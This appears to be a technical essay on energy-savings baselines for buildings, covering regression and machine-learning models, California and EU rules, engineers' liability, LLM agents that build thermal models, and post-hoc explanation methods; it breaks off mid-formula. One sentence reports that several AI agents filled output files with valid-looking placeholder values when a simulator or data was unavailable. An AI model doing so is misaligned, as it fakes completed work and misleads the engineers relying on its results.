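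The engineer fits the three parameters to readings from before the work, then enters the weather from after it. Suppose the owner has halved the U-value of the walls. On a 5 °C day the baseline gives 72 kWh and the meter should read 60, so the insulation has saved 12 kWh. On an 11 °C day the figures are 40 and 33, a saving of only 7 kWh. The same insulation appears to save less in a mild winter. CPUC's *Rulebook for Programs and Projects Based on Normalized Metered Energy Consumption* (2025) deals with this by using two measures. Customers' incentives depend on avoided energy use, the saving in the weather that occurred. For the final claim, the analyst adjusts both years to typical weather.

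Other changes, such as a new tenant with more computers, do not fit into the regression. Under the rulebook, these are non-routine events, and the engineer must estimate their effect separately, for example with a submeter or an engineering calculation. A more sophisticated baseline does not remove the need for these estimates, which are often where analysts disagree.

Analysts mostly judge a baseline's fit by two measures besides R². The CV(RMSE) is the root mean square error divided by average use. The normalized mean bias error (NMBE) is the average error divided by average use, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Site-Level NMEC Technical Guidance* (Granderson, Gruendling and colleagues, 2019) recommends a CV(RMSE) below 25 per cent, an NMBE within 0.5 per cent of zero and an R² above 0.7, but not as pass-or-fail criteria. A programme that finds 50 of 250 buildings outside the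 limits can still go ahead if it explains how it will deal with them. Under Guideline 14, the uncertainty in the saving should also be no more than half the saving, at 68 per cent confidence, unless the project follows the guideline's prescriptive path.

The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) covers the procedure around the model. The statement of principles from its publisher, the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO), calls for documenting the data, algorithms, software and assumptions so that "any involved party or independent reviewer can understand" how the work followed the agreed plan. EVO's *Adherence with IPMVP* adds that the project's stakeholders must understand and approve that plan. Both passages are about understanding the procedure, so a building owner can agree to a plan that names a neural network, its inputs and its training period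 without knowing how the network produces any particular number.

### Tests of automated and proprietary baselines

A good fit to past data does not guarantee a good forecast, so Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested forecasts directly in *Accuracy of automated measurement and verification (M&V) techniques for energy savings* (Granderson, Touzani and colleagues, 2016). The researchers collected electricity readings from 537 commercial buildings with no known major efficiency work. For the 441 with two full years of data, they trained ten models on the first year and compared the predictions with readings from the second. The models could use only the outdoor temperature, the date and the time. Several models came from software companies, and the researchers could test them "without needing to know the specific algorithm".

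These buildings have no known retrofits, so a baseline that was too high would have shown a false saving. The table gives this false saving for five of the models.

| Model | Median error in daily use (CV(RMSE)) | Median false saving | Buildings without a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average week, ignoring the weather | 16.9% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Time-of-week-and-temperature regression | 12.7% | 1.3% | 0 |
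| Combination of tree ensembles and an average week | 11.7% | 0.6% | 26 |
| Gridium's regression | 11.7% | −0.4% | 7 |
| Lucid Design Group's nearest-neighbour method | 11.8% | 3.0% | 24 |

The tree ensembles, which are black-box models, beat the public regression by one percentage point but produced no prediction for 6 per cent of the buildings. On this evidence, an owner loses little accuracy by choosing the regression. A later result from the same laboratory is more favourable to machine learning. Touzani, Granderson and Fernandes (2018), in *Gradient boosting machine for modeling the energy consumption of commercial buildings*, tested gradient-boosted trees on 410 buildings and found them more accurate than a piecewise linear regression in over 80 per cent of cases. That figure does not show how much more accurate they were.

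Some buildings also have large errors that the medians don't show. With the time-of-week regression, a quarter of the buildings would have shown a false saving of about 6 per cent or more, and another quarter a false increase of about 4 per cent or more. Granderson, Touzani and colleagues note that tuning up a building's existing systems saves a median of 16 per cent, which would usually stand out against errors of this size, though a 5 per cent saving in one building might not. They also suggest that some of the apparent bias could be a real drop in energy use, if the buildings' use was already falling.

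The researchers used a convenience sample of buildings, most of them in California or Washington, DC. A developer of one of the competing models supplied the Californian data. Errors were notably larger in Washington. The researchers attribute this to its more extreme seasons, but acknowledge that the Californian buildings may have been selected less randomly.

EVO offers the procedure as a public service. A developer receives a year of hourly electricity and temperature data for 367 North American buildings and submits predictions for the following year. The listed submissions date from April 2019 to April 2025 and include public regressions, gradient boosting and many private models whose owners EVO does not name. If a model will be used only for forecasting, a buyer can learn most of what they would from inspecting the code from this kind of test, provided their building resembles those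 in the test.

Regressions can also be hard to explain. With hourly data, the time-of-week regression has 168 terms, one for each hour of the week, plus its temperature terms. *Whats going on in there*, a report by Efficiency Vermont, which funds efficiency projects, finds that this model performs well "at the expense of explainability". The programme's engineers want to tell building managers what drives their consumption, and a good forecast alone does not show that.

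### California's conditions for payment

Under normalized metered energy consumption (NMEC), California pays some efficiency programmes according to savings measured at the meter. *On their best performance* (2024), by Torok, Rudolph and colleagues at the CPUC and the consultancy DNV, describes a conflict of interest, because a company running a programme may now calculate the savings that determine its own payment. Independent evaluators used to do that work. In the Berkeley test, the median false saving ranged from 3 per cent to slightly below zero depending on the tool, so a company that could pick its tool afterwards would have a reason to pick one that overstated savings.

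Under section III.3.A of the CPUC rulebook (version 2.1, September 2025), programmes that apply one calculation to a whole group of buildings must choose the method and software before they start. All programmes must give commission staff and consultants their algorithms and software on request, and must document their calculations well enough for the programme administrator, the CPUC and its evaluators to repeat them and "reach the same result". Repeating a neural network's calculation may take more than the meter data, because two training runs can produce different models. The company would have to supply the trained weights, or the random seed and software versions that produced them.

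The rulebook defines proprietary methods as those "not necessarily available to the public for inspection and/or modification". It allows them on the extra conditions that the programme administrator submits the method to the CPUC for advance approval, cites any independent verification, and describes why the method suits the programme. The CPUC says it prefers public methods because outside experts can examine and improve them, and it may later prescribe particular ones.

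Companies objected to these conditions when the commission revised the rules in 2019. According to CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Issuing Revised Rulebook for Programs and Projects* (2020), Gridium and kW Engineering argued that open-source software is not necessarily more valid than proprietary software, and Gridium wanted the same review for both. Power TakeOff objected to handing over its software at all. The judge dropped one of the proposed filings but kept the extra review and the inspection. She reasoned that staff already handle confidential information and that state law already gives the commission access to computer models that utilities use to support their case. Gridium's own tool did as well as any in the Berkeley test, which supports its point about accuracy. But the commission also has to be able to audit a payment, and a good average score does not show that a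 company has calculated a particular saving correctly.

These conditions do not rule out a black-box model. The Berkeley guidance for the programme gives "artificial neural network" as an example of a model form that a plan might describe. The plan must explain why the analyst chose the model, by justifying the choice of inputs and the expected fit to the buildings, but it does not have to explain how the model arrived at an individual result.

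For single-building projects, the rulebook also requires a forecast of the saving before the work begins, and forbids rules of thumb such as a fixed fraction of annual use. A confounded model gets this kind of forecast wrong. The forecast does not affect the incentive payment, which depends on the later measurement. Its main remaining use is to weight the expected lifetimes of the different measures. But an owner deciding whether to go ahead still relies on the forecast, and the payment terms do not protect owners from a bad one.

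### Building codes and energy certificates

Under building codes, the authority usually prescribes the calculation or approves the software. Officials need two assessors to reach the same result for the same house, and this matters more to them than whether the result matches next year's energy bill.

In England, developers of new homes must meet the Future Homes Standard. DESNZ's *SAP 10.3* (2026), the latest version of the government's home-rating method, has been an approved way to show compliance since 24 March 2026. DESNZ had planned to launch a replacement, the Home Energy Model, at the same time, but decided during final checks to delay it, according to its *Home Energy Model* page. On 8 June 2026 the government's *Standard Assessment Procedure* page still listed SAP 10.3 as the only approved method, with the new model due "in the coming months". According to Elmhurst Energy's *where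 is the home energy model* (2026), developers will be able to use either method for two years after the launch. The new model will then take over once the government is confident in it.

Moving from SAP to the Home Energy Model changes how people can check a rating. SAP works month by month on a numbered worksheet that a person could fill in by hand. The Home Energy Model simulates a home every half hour, or 17,520 times a year, so nobody will follow a whole rating on paper. Its equations are still physical, and the British government has made the code open, so an expert can inspect any of them. The government evidently considers a more detailed calculation worth having even though an ordinary assessor can no longer trace the result.

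The European Union's 2024 buildings directive lets each member state choose its method for rating buildings' energy performance, within a common framework. Governments had to write most of the directive into national law by 29 May 2026. The first annex requires states to describe their method by reference to a set of European standards, and the method must be "transparent and open to innovation". Ratings can be based on either calculated or metered energy use. If a state uses meter readings, its method must separate out the effects of occupants' behaviour and local climate, which a machine-learning model could in principle do. The word "transparent" would require states to publish the method, but the annex does not define it to mean that an assessor must be able to follow the method.

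American codes put more weight on testing the software. ASHRAE's Standard 90.1 is the basis of many state and city codes for commercial buildings. The current edition is from 2025 (ASHRAE, 2026), though many states still enforce older ones. A designer who uses simulation to comply under Appendix G must choose a program that can simulate a full year hour by hour, including the heat that walls and floors store. The program must also be run on the test cases in ASHRAE Standard 140. These cases came only with example results until the 2023 edition added acceptance ranges. ASHRAE (2025) explains in an addendum to 90.1 that codes can now require a program's results to fall within those ranges.

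None of this requires open code, and designers commonly use commercial programs whose source is private. Local officials check the inputs instead. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *ASHRAE 90.1* page describes a review manual that guides officials in verifying that the simulated design matches the drawings, that the designer set up the comparison building correctly, and that the simulation ran without errors.

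Appendix G is stricter about features that the program cannot simulate. The designer may calculate their effect separately, but must document each step in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. The designer must also vary each input from half to double its assumed value and report how energy use changes. This sensitivity analysis is the closest the codes come to a requirement on how a model behaves.

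California's own code, Title 24, controls the software more strictly. The 2025 edition has applied to new permit applications since 1 January 2026. Designers who do not follow its prescriptive list of measures must use a program that the California Energy Commission has approved. State law directs the commission to develop a public-domain program, and commercial alternatives must agree with the commission's reference method within set tolerances. Even if a neural network trained to imitate the reference software matched it closely on most buildings, a designer could not submit the network's results unless the commission had approved it as a compliance program.

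A code official needs a model that ranks houses consistently, while an owner planning a retrofit also needs accurate predictions of energy use. A method that overstates the energy use of every old house by a fifth can still rank those houses consistently, so approval under a code is not evidence of predictive accuracy.

### The published regression behind the ENERGY STAR score

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives existing buildings an ENERGY STAR score from 1 to 100, and for many building types it calculates the score with an ordinary regression. The agency fits an equation to data from a national survey of buildings to predict energy use intensity from factors such as opening hours, number of workers and climate. It then divides a building's actual use by the predicted use. An office that uses 150 kWh/m² when the equation predicts 200 has a ratio of 0.75. If a quarter of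 comparable offices have a lower ratio, the score is 75.

For each type of building, the EPA publishes the coefficients and the table that converts ratios into scores. An owner who disputes a score can recalculate it in a spreadsheet and see how much each input contributed to the prediction. Researchers have proposed machine-learning replacements, which would be less transparent.

The equation deliberately omits insulation and boiler efficiency. If it included them, it would predict high energy use for a badly insulated office, and the office's score would not reflect the poor insulation. As a result, although the regression is open and short, the score can show that a building uses more energy than its peers but not whether new windows or some other retrofit would help.

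### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a law that requires interpretability. Developers of "high-risk" systems must make them "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", document how they work, and allow for human oversight. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

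Most building energy tools will fall outside both groups. Annex III covers fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and does not list energy ratings, retrofit advice or savings calculations. It does include safety components in the supply of gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that shuts down a district heating network when the pressure rises dangerously could count as one, but a model that forecasts the network's load to save fuel normally would not. A safety control inside a gas boiler could come under the product rules.

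A less obvious case is a council that uses a model to choose which low-income households receive free insulation. The annex covers systems that authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential public assistance, so the council's model might be covered, depending on whether the grant counts as essential assistance. If it is, the households could also ask for an explanation of the model's part in the decision. An engineer who used the same model to advise a private landlord would have no duty under the Act to give such an explanation.

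### The engineer's liability

An engineer who signs a design is responsible for it, whatever software produced the numbers. California's licensing law requires an engineer in responsible charge of a project to direct it through "initiative, skill, and independent judgment". The ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence. If a client sues for negligence, a court will usually ask whether the engineer took the care a reasonably competent engineer would have taken in the same circumstances. English law uses a similar test of reasonable skill and care.

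Under that test, an inaccurate prediction is not negligent in itself. In one comparison, for example, the model of Jain and colleagues predicted savings from new windows in small hotels that were about twice as large as the simulated ones. An engineer who passed on such a figure without checking it, knowing that the hotel would borrow against it, would be in a weak position. That position would be much stronger if the engineer had compared the figure with a simulation or a hand calculation of the heat loss and told the client about the difference. A readable model makes such checks easier, but an engineer can also check an opaque model's answer without knowing how the model produced it.

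Accepted practice also affects which models engineers choose. ASHRAE (2025) states in an addendum to Guideline 14 that conformance with its guidelines is voluntary and that it does not guarantee the performance of anything designed or tested under them. An engineer who follows the guideline therefore cannot blame ASHRAE if the savings fail to appear. But following it is useful evidence of competent practice, and its recommended whole-building models are all regressions. An engineer who uses a neural network instead has to justify the choice without that support. This may discourage engineers more than the opacity does, since they routinely sign the results of hourly simulations they could not trace by hand.

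Some contracts are stricter and require an energy service company that guarantees a saving to pay for any shortfall, however carefully it worked. The amount owed then depends on the baseline, so both sides need to be able to recalculate it. They can ensure this by agreeing on the model, the data and the treatment of non-routine events before the work starts, as the IPMVP also calls for.

### Reproducing a result and understanding it

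The rules differ most in who may see the equations, and in whether anyone tests the software.

| Rule or standard | Open equations | Reproducible result | Software test | Accuracy against meters | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California utility hearings | To the parties | Yes | No | No threshold | Basic logic of the model |
| California NMEC rulebook | To staff, on request | Yes | Evidence if available | Fit assessed | Why the method suits the programme |
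| IPMVP | Documented | Reviewer can follow the work | No | In proportion to the project | How the work followed the plan |
| ASHRAE 90.1 | No | Official checks inputs and reports | Yes | No | Sensitivity analysis for special cases |
| California Title 24 | Public reference method | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK SAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses only | No | No | Assessment before sale | "Appropriate" level | Yes |

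A calculation can be reproducible or published without anybody understanding it, though people who cite such rules as a reason to avoid black-box models often assume otherwise. A small neural network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units each has 4,929 weights and biases. A company could print all of them in an appendix, together with the few lines of arithmetic that combine them, and anyone could then enter the same building and get exactly the same prediction. The appendix would arguably meet the requirement in section 1822 for all the equations and assumptions, but a reader could study it for a week without learning whether the network predicts lower energy use with thicker insulation.

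Rule 10.3 is harder to satisfy in this way, because an experienced professional must be able to understand the "basic logical processes". A lawyer for the company could argue that a diagram of the layers and a description of the training are enough, since the rule accepts algorithms and flow charts as descriptions. An opponent could reply that these describe how the network learned but not the resulting logic. The wording supports either reading. It dates from a time when a model's author wrote its logic and only needed to share it.

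Regulators already accept some methods that no one fully understands yet. In the group programmes that Torok and colleagues reviewed, the method used to determine savings claims adjusts each participant's baseline with the average hourly consumption of similar customers outside the programme. They found no evidence that it is worse than traditional methods, but write that a complete understanding of it "will take time".

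Reproducing a model's results catches arithmetic errors, altered data and a model swapped afterwards, but it cannot catch a mistake in the model itself, because the second analyst will reproduce it. The sensitivity analysis in ASHRAE 90.1 is better at exposing such mistakes, although it applies only to calculations outside the main simulation. If a designer had to submit results from a model like the one in the ComStock study, with the chiller's efficiency varied from half to double its assumed value, the official would probably see energy use rise as the chiller became more efficient, and could question this without understanding gradient-boosted trees.

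## Models whose parameters an engineer can read

An official who varies an input from half to double its assumed value tests a model without examining its parameters. Some models can also be checked more directly, because their fitted parameters correspond to building properties that an engineer can estimate in another way. The simplest such model is the regression for a gas-heated home.

### Reading a heat loss coefficient from gas bills

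The three parameters of a change-point regression for gas use are the balance temperature, the base load and the slope. The balance temperature is the outdoor temperature where heating starts and the regression line bends, which gives the model its name. A day one degree colder than that counts as one degree-day, and the slope is the extra gas used per degree-day.

The slope follows from the heat balance of the house. If the sun, the occupants and their appliances supply G watts, the heating must supply

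H × (T_in − T_out) − G = H × (T_in − G/H − T_out)

Heating therefore starts when the outdoor temperature falls below T_in − G/H. For the example house, that is 20 − 600/200 = 17 °C. Each further degree adds 24 × H watt-hours of heat a day, and a boiler of efficiency η burns somewhat more gas than that:

slope = 24 × H ÷ (1,000 × η) kWh per degree-day

With its 90 per cent efficient boiler, the example house has the familiar slope of 5.3.

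Suppose an engineer fits the regression to a year of meter readings and gets a slope of 8 instead. That implies a heat loss coefficient of 300 W/K, 50 per cent more than the survey found. Either the survey, the assumed efficiency or the data must be wrong, so the engineer knows what to inspect. The survey left out thermal bridges, which would add 52 W/K under BRE's rule and explain about half the difference. A wall U-value of 1.3 instead of 0.5, or 1.9 air changes per hour instead of 0.7, would explain all of it. If the survey is right, the boiler could be only 60 per cent efficient, or the gas meter could also serve the flat next door.

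The balance temperature also helps distinguish high heat loss from a poor boiler. A house that really loses 300 W/K, with the same 600 W of free heat, needs heating below 18 °C, whereas a poor boiler leaves the balance temperature at 17 °C. This evidence is weak, because setting the thermostat to 21 °C would also raise the balance temperature by a degree.

In *Smart Meter Enabled Thermal Efficiency Ratings (SMETER)* (2026), Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero suggests this kind of comparison to housing providers. It describes a trial in 56 homes, run partly by a company that sells such measurements, in which measured heat loss differed from calculated heat loss in 70 per cent of cases. Most of the homes lost less heat than expected, so some could manage with a smaller heat pump. The department also warns that a poor result will generally not show which part of the building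 is at fault, and recommends follow-up work such as infra-red surveys to find out.

### How software finds the bend

The software has to find the balance temperature as well as the slope and the base load. Most programs try many candidate temperatures or use a general optimisation routine. *Enhancing interpretability and automation in data-driven energy modelling* (Manfren, Liao and Nastasi, *Applied Energy*, 2025) replaces this search with direct formulas. Its program sorts the days by temperature and splits them into a cold group and a warm group at each possible point. The average of the warm group gives the base load, a straight line through the cold group gives the slope, and the balance temperature is where that line reaches the base load. The program keeps the split with the smallest sum of squared errors.

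Five days from the example house illustrate the steps, assuming hot water and cooking use 8 kWh a day. The house uses 72, 56 and 40 kWh of gas on days of 5, 8 and 11 °C, and 8 kWh on days of 19 and 21 °C. If the program divides the days between 11 and 19 °C, the base load is 8 kWh a day, the slope is 32/6 = 5.3 kWh a day per °C, and the balance temperature, where the two lines meet, is 17 °C. The lines then fit all five days exactly. If the program puts the 11 °C day in the warm group, the base load rises to 18.7 kWh a day, the balance temperature falls to 15 °C, and the regression overestimates gas use on the 19 and 21 °C days by nearly 11 kWh each, so the program would reject that division.

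Before fitting, the program also checks the shape of the data. Energy use should rise at a steady or increasing rate as the weather moves away from mild. If a curve through the data shows that rate falling, the program flags an anomaly. The cause may be a measurement error or a boiler that has reached its maximum output.

Manfren and colleagues compared their program with ASHRAE's older software on a standard collection of artificial datasets (39 by their count, although the three groups they list add up to 41). The two programs produced almost identical fits in most cases. Theirs took 2.6 seconds for the whole collection and ASHRAE's took 10.6, but they ran ASHRAE's from inside another program, which may have slowed it down.

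Results on two real sites were more mixed. At Hale Court, a sheltered housing scheme in Portsmouth that was retrofitted in stages, the regression's R² on test days was 0.91 in the first stage, 0.84 in the second and 0.46 in the third. In an Italian passive house, the model of monthly cooling had an R² of 0.88 on the test months but a CV(RMSE) of 60 per cent, four times the guideline's limit for monthly data. Very efficient buildings use so little energy that even small errors are proportionally large. These tests measured fit and speed but did not check the slopes against an independent measurement of heat loss.

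### Curves, trees and formulas

Three other kinds of model keep some of this legibility while fitting more complicated patterns.

A generalized additive model replaces the straight line with a separate curve for each input, such as outdoor temperature, hour of the day and sunshine, and adds the curves together. The procedure fits the curves to the data but penalises unnecessary wiggles. An engineer can plot each curve and read it separately. For the example house, the temperature curve would fall by about 5.3 kWh per degree and flatten near 17 °C, without anyone having specified a bend. If the house had a heat pump instead of a boiler, the curve would get steeper in very cold weather, because the heat pump then delivers less heat per unit of electricity. The slope at any one temperature would then reflect both heat loss and the heat pump's performance.

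Adding separate curves also misses cases where the effect of one input depends on another. Halving the walls' U-value saves 12 kWh of gas on a 5 °C day but only 7 kWh on an 11 °C day, because heat loss is a U-value multiplied by a temperature difference. An additive model of many houses, with one curve for U-value and one for temperature, would give the same saving on both days. The modeller can add a joint surface for the two inputs, but this makes the model somewhat harder to read.

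A decision tree divides the data into groups using thresholds and predicts the average of each group. Across seven days at the example house, with outdoor temperatures of 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17 and 20 °C, gas use falls from 88 kWh on the coldest day to 8 kWh on the two warmest. A single split between 8 and 11 °C gives the smallest squared error, so a tree with one split predicts 72 kWh for the colder days and 20 kWh for the others. The rule is easy to follow, and in an office a similar tree might show that the ventilation runs on Sundays. But the tree has no slope, so an engineer cannot convert it into a heat loss coefficient.

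Symbolic regression searches through formulas made of simple operations, such as addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers, and favours those that are both short and accurate. From the seven days it might recover the change-point equation. With data from many houses it might find that H multiplies the temperature difference, which would be a real physical insight. It might also return this formula, which has an R² of 0.99 on the same seven days:

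E = 104 − 7.1 × T + 0.106 × T²

The formula is as short as the change-point equation, but it behaves badly outside the range of the data.

| Outdoor temperature | Actual gas use, and change-point regression (kWh) | Tree with one split (kWh) | Quadratic formula (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 56 | 72 | 54 |
| −5 °C | 125 | 72 | 142 |
| 30 °C | 8 | 20 | −14 |

An engineer who plotted the quadratic would notice the negative gas use, which is an advantage over a network with thousands of weights, but the numbers 7.1 and 0.106 still don't correspond to anything in the house. Manfren and colleagues count symbolic regression among the most advanced interpretable methods because its formulas often match known physical laws, but they did not test it or the other two methods on buildings.

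Analysts can gain accuracy by adding up many decision trees, but nobody can read the resulting model. In the Efficiency Vermont report *What's going on in there?*, Iwayemi, Hullstrung and colleagues (2021) compared gradient-boosted trees with the time-of-week-and-temperature regression at eight grocery stores. The trees' CV(RMSE) was 15 per cent lower, and their adjusted R² was about 4 per cent higher. The regression was already hard to explain, so switching to the trees would have made the model only a little harder for the stores' managers to understand.

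### Readable numbers without a physical meaning

The slope of the gas regression determines only the ratio of heat loss to boiler efficiency. A house that loses 300 W/K with a 90 per cent efficient boiler has the same slope as one that loses 200 W/K with a 60 per cent efficient boiler, and more gas meter readings will not distinguish the two. Heat loss is identifiable, meaning that the data can determine it, only if the engineer also measures something else, such as the heat leaving the boiler.

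Gaps in the data can have the same effect. On one of the artificial datasets, ASHRAE's software fitted a slope of 26.0 and the program by Manfren and colleagues fitted a slope of 12.5, both with an R² of 0.57. The steeper line starts at 25.5 degrees and the gentler one at 26, so both predict about the same energy use at 25. The data apparently included no colder temperatures that would have shown which slope was right. In a real house, the steeper slope would mean that heat is lost about twice as fast.

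Correlated inputs can also make coefficients misleading. If an analyst enters readings from two nearby weather stations, the regression may give one a coefficient of −9.3 and the other +4.0. The coefficients sum to −5.3 and the forecasts are excellent, but the second coefficient has the wrong sign. Leaving an input out does not solve this, because the remaining coefficient absorbs its effect. Suppose the sun supplies 200 W to the example house on a typical 5 °C day and 500 W on a typical 14 °C day. The heating load then falls by 2,100 W over those nine degrees, and a regression on temperature alone would give a heat loss coefficient of 233 W/K instead of 200.

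Gondian and Thiery deal with this in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) by adding sunshine to the equation, with its own coefficient. They mainly study the margin of error. Analysts commonly choose the balance temperatures that fit best and then calculate the uncertainty as if those temperatures were certain. Errors on successive days also tend to be similar, so a year of readings contains less information than 365 independent days would. In an earlier test on real buildings, the best method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true annual consumption only 71 per cent of the time, although some of those buildings may have changed between the two years. Gondian and Thiery therefore simulated thousands of French homes in which nothing else changed, and found that a Bayesian method allowing for both problems gave reliable intervals. Passing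 this test is weaker evidence about how the method would perform on real homes than failing it would have been.

The best evidence on real homes comes from a British retrofit scheme. According to the *GHG SMETER Project Executive Summary* (2025), researchers estimated heat loss coefficients for homes whose owners had received insulation grants. Methods that used only smart-meter and weather data gave plausible results for 54 to 55 per cent of the homes, while those that also used indoor temperatures did so for 66 to 69 per cent. A plausible estimate only had to lie between 50 and 1,000 W/K and fit the data well enough. The researchers could not test accuracy because they had no independent measurements of heat loss.

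On average, insulation lowered the estimates by about 20 W/K, from about 250 W/K, while a calculation from survey data predicted a fall of 60 W/K. The gap is hard for an engineer to explain, even though both numbers are easy to read. The surveys may have overstated the original heat loss, the records did not give the insulated area, and some households may have kept their homes warmer afterwards. The researchers conclude that the smart-meter method works for groups of 50 homes or more but cannot judge the work on a single home. The owner of the example house therefore could not rely on it to check whether wall insulation had removed the 30 W/K it should.

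### A linear model against machine learning in a Swiss flat

Controlling a heating system is a harder test for a simple model, because the controller has to predict how a room will respond. In *Physics-informed linear regression is competitive with two Machine Learning methods*, Bünning, Huber and colleagues (2021) tested predictive controllers in two bedrooms of an occupied flat in Dübendorf, Switzerland. They trained three kinds of model on data from 370 days of normal operation and ran 156 days of experiments over two years.

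| Model | Fitted parameters | Time to choose the next settings |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed linear regression | 52 | 0.2 s |
| Random forest with a small regression in each leaf | about 270 | 1.5 s |
| Neural network with a restricted shape | about 1,000 | 3.0 s |

The regression comes from the same heat balance as the example house. It predicts the next room temperature as a weighted sum of 13 quantities, each at four successive times. The quantities include the temperatures of the room, its neighbour and the outside air, the heating or cooling supplied, and the sunshine at nine times of day. In the physics-informed version, the researchers required every weight to be zero or positive, so extra heat or warmer weather cannot lower the predicted temperature.

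All three models controlled the rooms satisfactorily. Predictive control used an estimated 33 and 26 per cent less heating energy in the two bedrooms than the flat's ordinary thermostat, and 32 and 49 per cent less cooling energy. Bünning and colleagues had too few days with each model to estimate its savings separately, so they pooled the models, and the results don't show which was best. They also did not run the neural network in the heating season. Some of the saving came from letting the temperature drift further during the day.

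The models differed more clearly in a test on recorded data from one bedroom. The researchers trained each model on varying amounts of data, used it to predict the temperature an hour ahead and repeated the procedure 100 times. The regression had the lowest median error at every amount of data. The forest and the neural network improved with more data but levelled off at a higher error than the regression. Bünning and colleagues conclude that the machine-learning models could not learn the physical relationships on their own, even with plenty of data.

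That conclusion depends on the inputs. The regression received solar radiation converted to a vertical surface and separated by time of day to suit the windows, while the other models received horizontal solar radiation and the time. Bünning and colleagues propose giving the machine-learning models the physical inputs next. Until someone does, the test mainly shows that a linear model with well-prepared inputs can match or outperform a neural network in a flat like this one when predicting one hour ahead.

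The 52 weights are harder to read than a single slope. An engineer can check their signs, but the effect of the heating is spread over four weights, and some of it carries over to later hours through the room temperature. Those weights are also hard to estimate accurately from ordinary thermostat data. The researchers noticed that the controllers sometimes cooled hard in one step and not at all in the next. They attribute this to the training data, in which heating or cooling had largely offset the effect of the weather.

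### Language models that build thermal models

One practical reason to use a black box is to save an expert's time, but language models may now save that time for physical models too. *Exploring LLM-Powered Agents for Modeling Thermal Dynamics of Buildings* (Walczak and Bergés, 2026) describes an Amazon system that produced a separate model for each of 300 American homes. For each home, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025) wrote a physical model as computer code, and an ordinary optimiser fitted its parameters to thermostat data. Over ten rounds, the language model reviewed the errors and wrote an improved version. It then designed a neural network to correct the remaining errors. With one machine per home, an experiment on all 300 took about an hour.

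The models predicted indoor temperature for the next 24 hours. With the physical model alone, nine out of ten forecasts had an error (RMSE) below 1.7 °C. Adding the neural network lowered that limit to 0.8 °C. Including detailed advice on thermal modelling in the instructions made no significant difference. Repeated runs for the same home could differ by several degrees Fahrenheit, but using separate data to choose the best of five runs noticeably improved the physical models.

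These results support readable models less than they first appear to. About half of the error disappeared only when the system added a neural network, which nobody can read. The physical part also used more tokens (the units of text that language models process), with a median of about 425,000 per home against 76,000 for the neural network. Walczak and Bergés could not check whether the fitted parameters were physically valid, because the language model did not always use the same form of equation. A landlord who wanted to rank 300 homes by heat loss would do better to fit the same form of regression to each one.

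In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared agents based on newer language models with engineers on eight tasks from real projects, two of which involved grey-box models. The agents scored 78 out of 100 on average, and the engineers scored 84. An average run took nine minutes and cost $0.58, whereas the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per task. In eleven runs of a heat-pump modelling task, the agents examined the errors at each outdoor temperature and found a cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed. Other agents build full simulations. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) cites one that extracts data from drawings, writes the simulation model and sets up its calibration.

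Using agents to build physical models weakens the argument that these models take too much labour, but not the argument that black boxes can be more accurate. An agent can write a neural network just as quickly. Writing the agents' instructions also still takes labour. Only 5 per cent of the agents' runs succeeded with the engineers' original instructions, compared with 76 per cent with a full specification, which took a median of 65 minutes to write.

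Checking the results also takes time. When a simulator or data source was unavailable, several agents in the tests by Jiang and colleagues filled the output files with placeholder values that looked valid. An engineer can check a change-point regression in a few minutes by converting its slope into watts per kelvin and comparing the result with a survey. To check a neural network from the same agent, the engineer would need a set of trusted measurements.

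## Explaining an opaque model after it has been trained

An engineer who cannot read a model's parameters can still run it many times with altered inputs and see how its predictions change. Partial dependence, LIME and SHAP are widely used post-hoc explanation methods that do this systematically. They can work from inputs and outputs alone, so an engineer can apply them to a neural network, a large collection of decision trees or a vendor's proprietary formula.

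### Average effects and local approximations

An example with two buildings shows what each method calculates. Suppose a model has correctly learned that heating energy equals the heating load divided by the heater's efficiency. An old building has a load of 100 and an efficiency of 0.8, so it uses 125 units of energy. A renovated building has a load of 60 and a heat pump with an efficiency of 3, so it uses 20.

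A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. The analyst sets every building in the dataset to the same efficiency, leaves the other inputs unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other efficiencies. For these two buildings, the average falls from 100 units at an efficiency of 0.8 to 26.7 at an efficiency of 3. The plot doesn't show that the better heater saves 91.7 units at the higher load and 55 at the lower one.

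LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, deals with one prediction at a time. The analyst creates artificial buildings, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear regression. The artificial buildings most like the real one get the most weight. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, describe a typical version with 5,000 artificial cases. Apart from a penalty for complexity, it looks for the linear model g that minimises

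Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) = exp(−d² ÷ σ²)

Here f(z) is the original model's prediction for artificial building z, d is the distance between z and the real building, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. Close to the renovated building, each extra unit of load adds 0.33 units of energy, and raising the efficiency by 1 removes 6.7. The efficiency coefficient is accurate only near that building. Lowering the efficiency from 3 back to 0.8 would add 55 units, but the linear model predicts 14.7. A larger σ covers more of the curve and changes the slope. A straight line drawn between efficiencies of 1 and 5, for example, falls by 12 units per step. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) warns that such settings heavily influence LIME's explanations.

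### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

SHAP explains the difference between one prediction and a reference, which is usually the average prediction for a background sample of buildings. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a prize among players who earned it together. The Shapley value of input i is

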